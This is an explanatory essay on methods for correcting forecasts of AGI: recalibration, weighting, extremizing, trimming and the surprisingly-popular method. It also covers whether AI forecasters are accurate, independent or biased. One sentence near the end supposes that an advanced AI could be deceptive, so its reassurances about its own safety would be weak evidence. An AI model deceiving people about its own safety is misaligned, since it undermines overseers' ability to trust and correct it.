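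### Recalibrating from past errors

Recalibration adjusts a forecast by a rule fitted to the errors of earlier forecasts. The usual rule works with log odds, where logit(*x*) = ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]:

logit(*p*) = *a* + *b* · logit(*q*).

An analyst fits *a* and *b* to the outcomes of settled contracts, then uses them to convert a new price *q* into a probability *p*. A negative *a* means that YES happened less often than prices implied. If *b* is above 1, prices were too close to 50%, as in the favorite–longshot bias. When *a* is zero, the rule raises the odds to the power *b*.

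*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, first released in February 2026, fitted this rule to Kalshi and Polymarket contracts separately by subject and time to settlement. Kalshi contracts trading at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics, 78% in sports and 69% in weather. The table lists some of the slopes (*b*) and what a 12-cent price would become under each long-run Kalshi slope if *a* were zero.

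| Subject | Kalshi, 12–24 hours | Kalshi, 2–7 days | Kalshi, over a month | 12¢ becomes | Polymarket, over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 | 3% | 1.34 |
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 3% | 1.08 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 6% | Not estimated |
| Crypto | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 6% | 1.07 |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 8% | Not estimated |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 13% | Not estimated |

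The sports slope of 1.74 corrects a price of 12 cents to a probability of 3%, because 12 cents implies odds of 0.136, and 0.136 to the power 1.74 is 0.031. The same slope corrects 70 cents to 81%. Corrections this large would matter a great deal if they applied to AGI.

But nobody has fitted such a slope to long-run questions about AI. The Kalshi categories don't include AI, and the Polymarket comparison left out technology launches along with other miscellaneous contracts. The longest horizon includes everything more than a month from settlement, so its slope may mostly describe contracts with two or three months to go. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* also found that the overall pattern poorly predicted the slopes for a subject left out of the fitting, and AGI is such a subject.

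Even for sports, the slope of 1.74 depends on how trades are weighted and which contracts are included. Weighting all trades equally, rather than by size, lowers it by 0.35. Among Kalshi contracts that traded at every stage from more than a month before settlement to the last day, the long-run sports slope was 1.37, which would correct a price of 12 cents to 6% instead of 3%. Many trades also concern the same event, and accounting for this makes the slopes' standard errors about 50 times larger than if every trade were independent. By this estimate, roughly half of the variation among slopes is noise.

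An analyst also can't safely extend a calibration trend from one month to three years. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* found that calibration in Kalshi's sports contracts doesn't change steadily as settlement approaches. It also cites studies of baseball and ice hockey betting in which the favorite–longshot bias was reversed. One explanation, which *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) takes from earlier work, is that the bias depends on how much private information traders have relative to noise. This balance shifts as news arrives, and news about AGI doesn't follow a schedule that is much the same every week, as news about games does.

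The choice of *a* can matter as much as the slope. In the single-name markets that Bartlett and O'Hara studied, contracts at 40 to 49 cents settled as YES 37% of the time. With a slope of 1, that corresponds to an *a* of about −0.31, which lowers a 70-cent price to 63%, whereas the sports slope raised it to 81%. An analyst choosing between these two rules for a contract on an AI company doesn't know whether to move the price up or down.

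A rule fitted to earlier contracts already corrects for any error that opportunity cost caused in them. Someone who adjusts a price for opportunity cost and then recalibrates it corrects part of that error twice. Kalshi also began paying interest partway through the period the slopes cover, so some of the error in the older trades may no longer occur.

### Giving better forecasters more weight

A forecasting site knows who made each forecast, so it can give more influence to people with good records. David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed a way to do this in 2015. For every settled question, they compare the crowd's score with the score it would have had without a given person. The average difference is that person's contribution. They drop everyone whose contribution is negative and weight everyone else in proportion to their contribution.

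Individual scores can miss a forecaster's value to the crowd. Suppose five people forecast many events that each have a 40% chance. Four of them always say 20%, and the fifth always says 90%. The fifth has the worst expected Brier score, 0.49 against 0.28 for the others. But including the fifth raises the crowd's mean from 20% to 34% and improves its expected score from 0.28 to 0.24, because the fifth person's overestimates partly offset the others' underestimates.

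The same example shows how the method can overshoot. Removing any one of the four would bring the mean slightly closer to 40%, so all four have negative contributions. The method therefore gives the fifth person all the weight, and the forecast becomes 90%. In a more varied crowd, other people would share the weight, but a site should still limit how much any one person gets.

The best evidence that weighting can help comes from a 2017 comparison of prediction markets and polls by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or a poll and asked them to forecast 261 geopolitical events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. But polls of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage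 was largest early in long-running questions, which is encouraging for AGI forecasts, although the long-running questions in that tournament lasted months.

Weighting helped less on Metaculus, where the retired weighted forecast barely beat the ordinary community forecast on questions settled in 2021. Even that small gain may not have come from the weights, because Metaculus says the model also calibrated each user's forecasts. Choosing a small elite did not work well either. On yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters, the five people with the best previous records did worse as a group than everyone else combined. The top 30 beat the rest only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, and no elite group clearly beat the whole crowd.

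An aggregator needs many settled questions to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives each of many unrelated events a 30% chance, while another always says 45%. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is better by 0.0225, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The expected difference reaches twice its standard error only after around 150 settled questions. A site can collect 150 results on questions that settle within weeks, but not on questions about whether AGI will arrive within a decade.

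So the weights have to come from short questions, such as next quarter's benchmark scores, which reveal little about whether current trends will continue for ten years. Short questions also reward fast updating. Someone who updates within an hour of every announcement scores better on them until others catch up, but that speed gives almost no advantage on a question about 2040.

A record on AI questions that took two or three years to settle would be more relevant, though few people have one. Until more do, a site could publish an equally weighted forecast alongside one weighted by track record. Suppose a fifth of a panel has strong records on short AI questions and gives AGI a 40% chance by some date, while the others give it 15%. The equally weighted mean is 20%. If each person with a strong record counts five times as much, the mean is 29%. Publishing both would show readers how much the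 forecast depends on the assumption that skill on short questions carries over to longer ones.

An analyst might use the size of a trade on an exchange as a stand-in for skill, but this can backfire. In Kalshi's political markets, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found a calibration slope of 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, so the large trades took place at prices further from the right probabilities. The evidence for the same pattern on Polymarket was inconclusive.

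### Moving an average away from 50%

People who combine poll answers often "extremize" the average, or move it further from 50%. The usual formula raises the odds to a power greater than 1, which is the same as recalibrating with *a* at zero and *b* above 1. In 2014, Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing. First, random errors tend to pull answers away from 0 and 100%, because someone whose true estimate is 98% has far more room to err downward than upward. Second, each person knows only part of the evidence and is properly cautious, while the group as a whole knows more.

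Suppose five people start at 50%, and each finds a separate clue that is 7/3 times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. All five say 70%, and so does their average. But anyone who saw all five clues would multiply the odds by 7/3 five times and reach 98.6%. If the five people had all found the same clue, 70% would be right and extremizing would be a mistake.

Forecasters of AGI read many of the same papers, benchmark results and essays, so their agreement reflects shared information more than independent evidence. An aggregator who treats a thousand forecasts based on the same scaling chart as a thousand independent pieces of evidence will become far too confident.

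Extremizing reduces a shared bias when people overestimate an unlikely event, but magnifies it when they underestimate one. In the earlier example of five people who had read an excited article, the true chance was 20% and the crowd said 35%. Squaring the odds gives 22%, which is nearly right. If the true chance were 35% and the crowd said 20%, squaring the odds would give 6%, increasing the error from 15 points to 29.

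Forecasters have mostly underestimated recent AI progress. Squaring the odds would have made this error worse, lowering the superforecasters' probability from 9.3% to 1% for the MATH result and from 2.3% to 0.06% for the Olympiad gold medal.

Moving the average forecast away from 50% may also push it in the wrong direction. Suppose five people all begin with a 5% chance of some disaster, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Each of them then says 9.5%. Someone with all the evidence would double the odds five times and say 63%. Squaring the odds of the average instead lowers it to 1%, because squaring lowers any probability below 50%, even though the evidence raised every forecast from 5%. An aggregator can fix this by moving the average away from the forecasters' starting point, but only if they agree on one, and forecasters of AI catastrophe don't.

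Extremizing a date forecast narrows its spread without moving the median. If a crowd gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2045, extremizing by squaring the odds changes these probabilities to 6%, 50% and 94%. Narrowing the spread would probably be a mistake for AI, because forecasters' ranges on the older Metaculus questions about quantities were already too narrow.

### Dropping extreme answers

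Trimming removes a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. It works well against jokes, typing errors and people who answer 0 or 100% to make a point. If 95 people say 5% and five say 99%, the mean is 9.7%. Trimming a tenth of the answers from each end lowers it to 5%.

Trimming extreme forecasts can remove the best-informed forecasters. Suppose 10 of 100 forecasters are informed and say 5%, while the others say 30%. The mean is 27.5%. Trimming a tenth from each end discards all ten informed forecasters and ten of the others, which raises the mean to 30%. If 20 forecasters were informed, trimming would still raise the mean, from 25% to about 27%. An aggregator who trims is therefore assuming that people far from the crowd are careless, and can check this only on questions that have resolved.

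On AI risk, the result depends much on that assumption. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the mean answer on extinction or disempowerment was 16.2%, and the median, which is the mean with everything but the middle trimmed away, was 5%. A trimmed mean would usually fall between the two, depending on how much the aggregator cut. Reporting several levels of trimming is more honest than choosing one, because it shows whether the average depends on a few very worried people or on a broad group.

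A site could instead remove people with poor records, regardless of what they forecast. But on Metaculus, removing the lowest-ranked forecasters made the community forecast slightly less accurate. New users start with a low ranking, so the procedure may have removed mostly newcomers, some of whom had useful information.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a method that can find an informed minority without any record of past performance. Each person gives their own answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than the group predicted.

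Suppose 100 people say whether a new AI system will pass a certain test this year. Seventy have seen an impressive demonstration and say yes. They expect 85% of the group to agree. The other 30 know that the company staged the demonstration and say no. They also know that most people haven't heard this, so they expect 75% to say yes. The average prediction is that 82% will say yes (0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 75), but only 70% do. "No" gets 30% of the votes, more than the predicted 18%, so the method picks "no", the minority answer.

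The method identifies the informed minority because those people understand the majority's view, while the majority doesn't know about their evidence. Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested it on US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, and it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. All of those questions already had answers that some people could know, which isn't true of the year AGI will arrive.

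The method fails if informed people don't realize they are in the minority. If the 30 in the example spent all their time with other skeptics and expected only 30% to say yes, the average prediction would be 68.5%. The actual share would still be 70%, so "yes" would be the surprisingly popular answer.

The method can also favor a minority that knows it is a minority but is wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 people believe that a company is hiding a finished AGI, and they expect 90% of the group to disagree. The other 90 have barely heard of the theory and expect 97% to reject it. The average prediction is 96% rejection, but only 90% reject the theory, so the method selects the theory as correct. People who expect AGI very soon often know that theirs is a minority view, as do people who expect an AI catastrophe. The method would tend to favor them whether or not they were right.

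Asa Palley and Jack Soll developed a related correction for numerical forecasts in 2019. In its simplest form, it takes the gap between the group's average and the average people expected, then moves the group's average that much further from the expected one. If the readers of the excited article give an average of 35% but expect the group to average 45%, the corrected figure is 25%. The reasoning is that people know what everyone has read but not what others have privately worked out, so their predictions of the group's average rely too heavily on the shared information.

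Applying this to AI would be fairly easy. The 2022 tournament already asked participants to predict other groups' answers as part of its reciprocal scoring, and a standing panel could ask the same of its own members. But people may misjudge each other for reasons unrelated to evidence. If forecasters overestimate their colleagues' excitement, perhaps because the most excited ones post the most, the correction will move the forecast too far toward caution.

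### Correcting one AGI contract

Kalshi's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2030 shows how much these methods can do in practice. Solflare lists it at 44%, with 26% for before 2028 and 15% for before 2027.

The listing has no date, which may cause a larger error than any bias. In June 2026, Kalshi's price for an announcement before 2027 was about 5 cents, so the listed 15% probably comes from another time. If the listed prices were right at the time, and 2026 ends without an announcement, the chance of one before 2030 falls from 44% to 34%, or (44 − 15)/(100 − 15). The estimates below assume that the price is still 44 cents and settlement is three years away.

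| Further assumptions | Chance that OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 |
|---|---|
| The price equals the probability | 44% |
| Informed traders have enough money, can buy YES at 46¢ and sell it at 42¢, could earn 5% elsewhere, and receive Kalshi's current 3.5% interest | 39% to 48% |
| The same, but without interest | 33% to 53% |
| The error resembles that of other long-run Kalshi contracts, with slopes from 0.96 to 1.74 and *a* at zero | 40% to 44% |
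| The contract behaves like Kalshi's other contracts on a single company or person | 37% |

The slope makes little difference here because the price is close to 50 cents. The comparison with single-company contracts matters more, but most of those contracts had far less than three years to run. The second row relies on a guess about the spread and assumes that informed traders pay attention to a market that probably has very little money in it.

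An aggregator who accepts the interest payment and considers both the second and last rows plausible could report a range of 37% to 48%. The range reflects judgment about which corrections are plausible and comes with no stated probability of containing the truth. If there were no interest, or if the price were out of date, the range would have to be wider or lower.

The estimates so far are for the chance that OpenAI announces AGI, not the chance that AGI arrives. As before, let *h* be the chance of an announcement if AGI arrives and *f* the chance of one if it doesn't. If *P* is the overall chance of an announcement, the chance of AGI is (*P* − *f*)/(*h* − *f*). With *h* at 60% and *f* at 5%, a *P* of 37% to 48% gives a 58% to 78% chance of AGI. With *h* at 80% and *f* at 30%, the same *P* gives 14% to 36%. Switching between these two defensible guesses about OpenAI's announcements moves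 the estimate by more than 40 percentage points, compared with a few points for the corrections for waiting and bias.

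## Whether AI forecasters can supply the missing correction

Every correction so far starts from probabilities that people have already given. AI forecasters could supply new probabilities, including on questions that few informed people have studied. An AI forecaster is a language model, usually a general one such as ChatGPT or Claude, run by a program that has it break the question into parts, search for sources and weigh what it finds. The program then turns the results into a probability.

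*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a trial of a forecasting system made by FutureSearch. Alexander used it to estimate the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and produced an estimate of 7% with 212 cited sources. Preseen's rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

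At that price, forecasts can cover questions that nobody would convene a panel for. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy, compares forecasts from three AI companies with those of experts and Metaculus. The experts answered questions about six events, and the AI systems also forecast events that were not in the experts' survey.

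### How accurate they are

The Forecasting Research Institute tests AI systems on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions, half generated from data such as stock prices and half taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. As Epoch AI points out, models can't have seen the answers in training because they make their forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes.

In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still more accurate than large language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. If the best system, made by Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters,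 chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one 41% of the time.

This doesn't prove that they are equal, since the test could easily miss a small difference. The superforecasters' answers also date from 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026.

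Each season, Metaculus avoids this problem by asking bots and its Pros, a group of top human forecasters, the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) compares a team of ten Pros with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant? |
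|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The best individual human forecasters still outperform the bots. In the summer season, four of the ten Pros beat every bot. But Pros took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

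People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's bot came third. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on August 20, with the summer cup still running. These rankings depend a lot on luck. Preseen's bot, third in spring, was 40th when Alexander checked the summer standings.

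AI forecasters are about as good as top human forecasters on questions that settle within months. But a forecaster can be this accurate and still be unable to correct a market.

### Accurate forecasts that only repeat the price

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the parity finding. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work to governments and companies, so it has a commercial reason to doubt that a cheaper product is as good. It objects that participants in the 2024 superforecaster baseline worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise. It also says that anyone with a sports or climate database could answer some of the supposedly harder market questions. Its earlier post, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, quotes a forecaster's warning that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually beat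 the human score by chance.

These criticisms of ForecastBench are fair, but the Metaculus results answer the one about old human forecasts. Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead over bots to support its argument, and that lead has since almost disappeared.

Good Judgment's most important objection here is that AI forecasters may be copying the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A system that repeats the market price will score well when the price is accurate, but it can't correct the price's errors. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. According to the system's own explanations, it had relied heavily on market prices.

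*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested. A Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so.

Dominus also examined the institute's own baseline models, which lack the research tools that other entries can use. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, these models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the market price would have scored 70.9.

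So most AI systems can't yet improve on a busy market. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by a little-known research group, reaches a similar conclusion from much of the same data. The price of an AGI contract with $1,500 of open interest may be easier to improve on, because it contains much less information. But researchers can't check this until enough of these contracts settle.

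### Cheap research and the remaining obstacles

If an AI forecaster's estimate is more accurate than the market price, low research costs make much smaller errors worth correcting. In the earlier example, a $10,000 study paid for itself only if the price was wrong by more than 10 cents. If the research costs $8, an error of a hundredth of a cent is enough, and fees then determine how large an error must be to be worth correcting.

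The saving matters most in small markets. Under Hanson's rule, a sponsor has to risk about $74,000 to repay a trader who spends $10,000 on research and moves a price from 20 cents to 5. If the research costs $8, the sponsor has to risk only about $59. This comparison assumes that the $8 forecast is as good as the $10,000 study, which is doubtful for questions about AGI, but a sponsor could pay for a hundred such forecasts and still save a great deal.

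Some anecdotal evidence suggests that bots already find neglected errors. A founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder said it couldn't do so again because it had already taken the easy profits and similar systems were competing for the rest. People whose bots lost money have less reason to talk to bloggers, so this story is weak evidence of what a typical bot earns.

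Profits like these would give well-informed traders more capital, but they also raise the opportunity cost of long contracts. A trader who could earn 20% a year on short questions would not bet against a 5% event in the four-year contract until YES cost 46 cents, even with interest. For a trader whose bot earns 50% a year, YES would have to cost 78 cents. Competition among bots should eventually lower those returns and make long contracts more attractive.

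AI also cannot let anyone collect a bet on extinction. A forecasting site could avoid both problems by publishing AI forecasts without betting, but the forecasts would then need to be accurate on their own.

### Why many models are not many opinions

Alexander expects that hundreds of AI agents could one day bet on each question and make its price as accurate as possible. This would work only if the agents made different mistakes.

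In the first of three studies in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested this by giving 568 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models saw each question and its background but did no research. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between the errors of different models was 0.77. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

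If *n* forecasts have errors with variance *σ*² and a correlation of *r* between each pair, the variance of their mean's error is

*σ*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

When *r* is 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and a million models are equivalent to only 1.3. When *r* is 0.2, a large crowd is equivalent to five independent forecasters.

But the 0.77 correlation overstates how alike the models are, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters independently pick random probabilities that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Both will be too low on every event that happens and too high on every event that doesn't, so their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. A better test would compare the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't.

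All three models gave probabilities that were too high on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. GPT-4o's were too high by 12 percentage points, Claude's by 7 and Gemini's by 14. The mean of the three was therefore about 11 points too high, and adding more copies of the same models wouldn't change that. Systems that research each question may have less of this bias, but their forecasts could also become more alike if they all find the same articles.

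Adding bots can even make a forecast worse. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros, compared with −0.3 for the ten best, evidently because the weaker bots' errors did not cancel out.

In a second study, Spiro looked for signs that people had begun to copy the models, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The community forecasts moved somewhat toward the models' later forecasts, but this could be because they were also moving toward the actual outcomes. The remaining effect was not statistically significant. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, so it can't rule out some copying.

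### Questions that nobody has tested well

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) lists kinds of questions on which AI forecasters' skill remains uncertain. One kind is conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a given party wins an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still worse at them than top superforecasters, and the institute is working on a new test.

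Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what a policy would cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be alarming, and governments have a 60% chance of signing a safety treaty if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Without a treaty, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if AI is alarming and 2% if it isn't. The treaty halves the risk in both cases. Yet the chance of catastrophe is 7.8% if governments sign and 3.7% if they don't, because they mostly sign when the danger is already high.

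A causal forecast about a treaty has to separate the treaty's effect from the reasons for signing it. Alexander suggests that AI could do this by making forecasts for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for a machine. To test the results, the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with history.

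The third item on the list is AI progress, which, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one. A single surprise proves little, but this one fits the errors of the 2022 tournament. Adding AI forecasters to a crowd could therefore have reinforced its bias on timelines.

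Skill on long-run questions is harder still to check. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argued that even excellent human forecasters are an imperfect fit for such questions, and developers likewise judge AI forecasters on short-run questions. The current Metaculus Cup, for example, lasts four months. Old predictions are of limited help because, as Open Philanthropy found, many were too vague to score. Researchers also can't simply test today's models on the questions from 2022, because the models may have been exposed to the answers. Spiro suspected such exposure on 27% of the Metaculus questions.

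A better approach would be to record AI forecasts now and score them as events unfold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* does this for the 169 people in the 2022 tournament. The institute has also developed "conditional trees", a method for finding questions that bear on a larger, more distant one. At $8 each, a thousand AI forecasts would cost $8,000. Researchers could also ask each system the same question in several ways, for example by using the paired task and occupation questions that produced dates 69 years apart in a survey. Inconsistent answers would warn researchers of a problem without a decades-long wait, though consistent answers wouldn't prove that a system was right.

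### Whether a language model is a neutral judge of AI

Language models learn from what people have written, so they may inherit those people's mistakes. Spiro's third study compared the errors of models and Metaculus forecasters across five subjects. On questions settled before ChatGPT's release, the models' and people's forecasts tended to err in the same direction in each subject, with a correlation of 0.87. On later questions, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro concludes that the models absorbed human biases from their training text. That is plausible, but neither correlation was statistically significant, and the later one is based on only 60 questions.

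The views about AI that a model inherits from its training text could push its forecasts in either direction, because that text includes company announcements, warnings of extinction and decades of skepticism. The text also ends before the model's release, so most of what the model has learned about AI concerns weaker systems. This may be one reason AI forecasters underestimate progress, and searching for recent news would only partly fix the problem.

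Alexander also suggests that a company's models could be biased, by design or by accident. The companies that make the leading models have a financial interest in what people believe about AI's progress and dangers, and forecasting startups mostly build on those models. Estimates of catastrophic risk have an additional problem, because if advanced AI is deceptive, its reassurances about its own safety would be weak evidence.

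People may also reject an AI forecast when it contradicts them. Alexander asked two systems for the chance of a verified treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, a policy Alexander's movement supports. They answered 1% and 2.2%. Alexander decided that such systems probably weren't reliable on this kind of question. That may well be right, and the systems' close agreement is weak evidence against it, since they may make the same mistakes. Comparing models from rival companies on questions about one another's products could reveal a bias toward their makers, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake about AI that all the models share.
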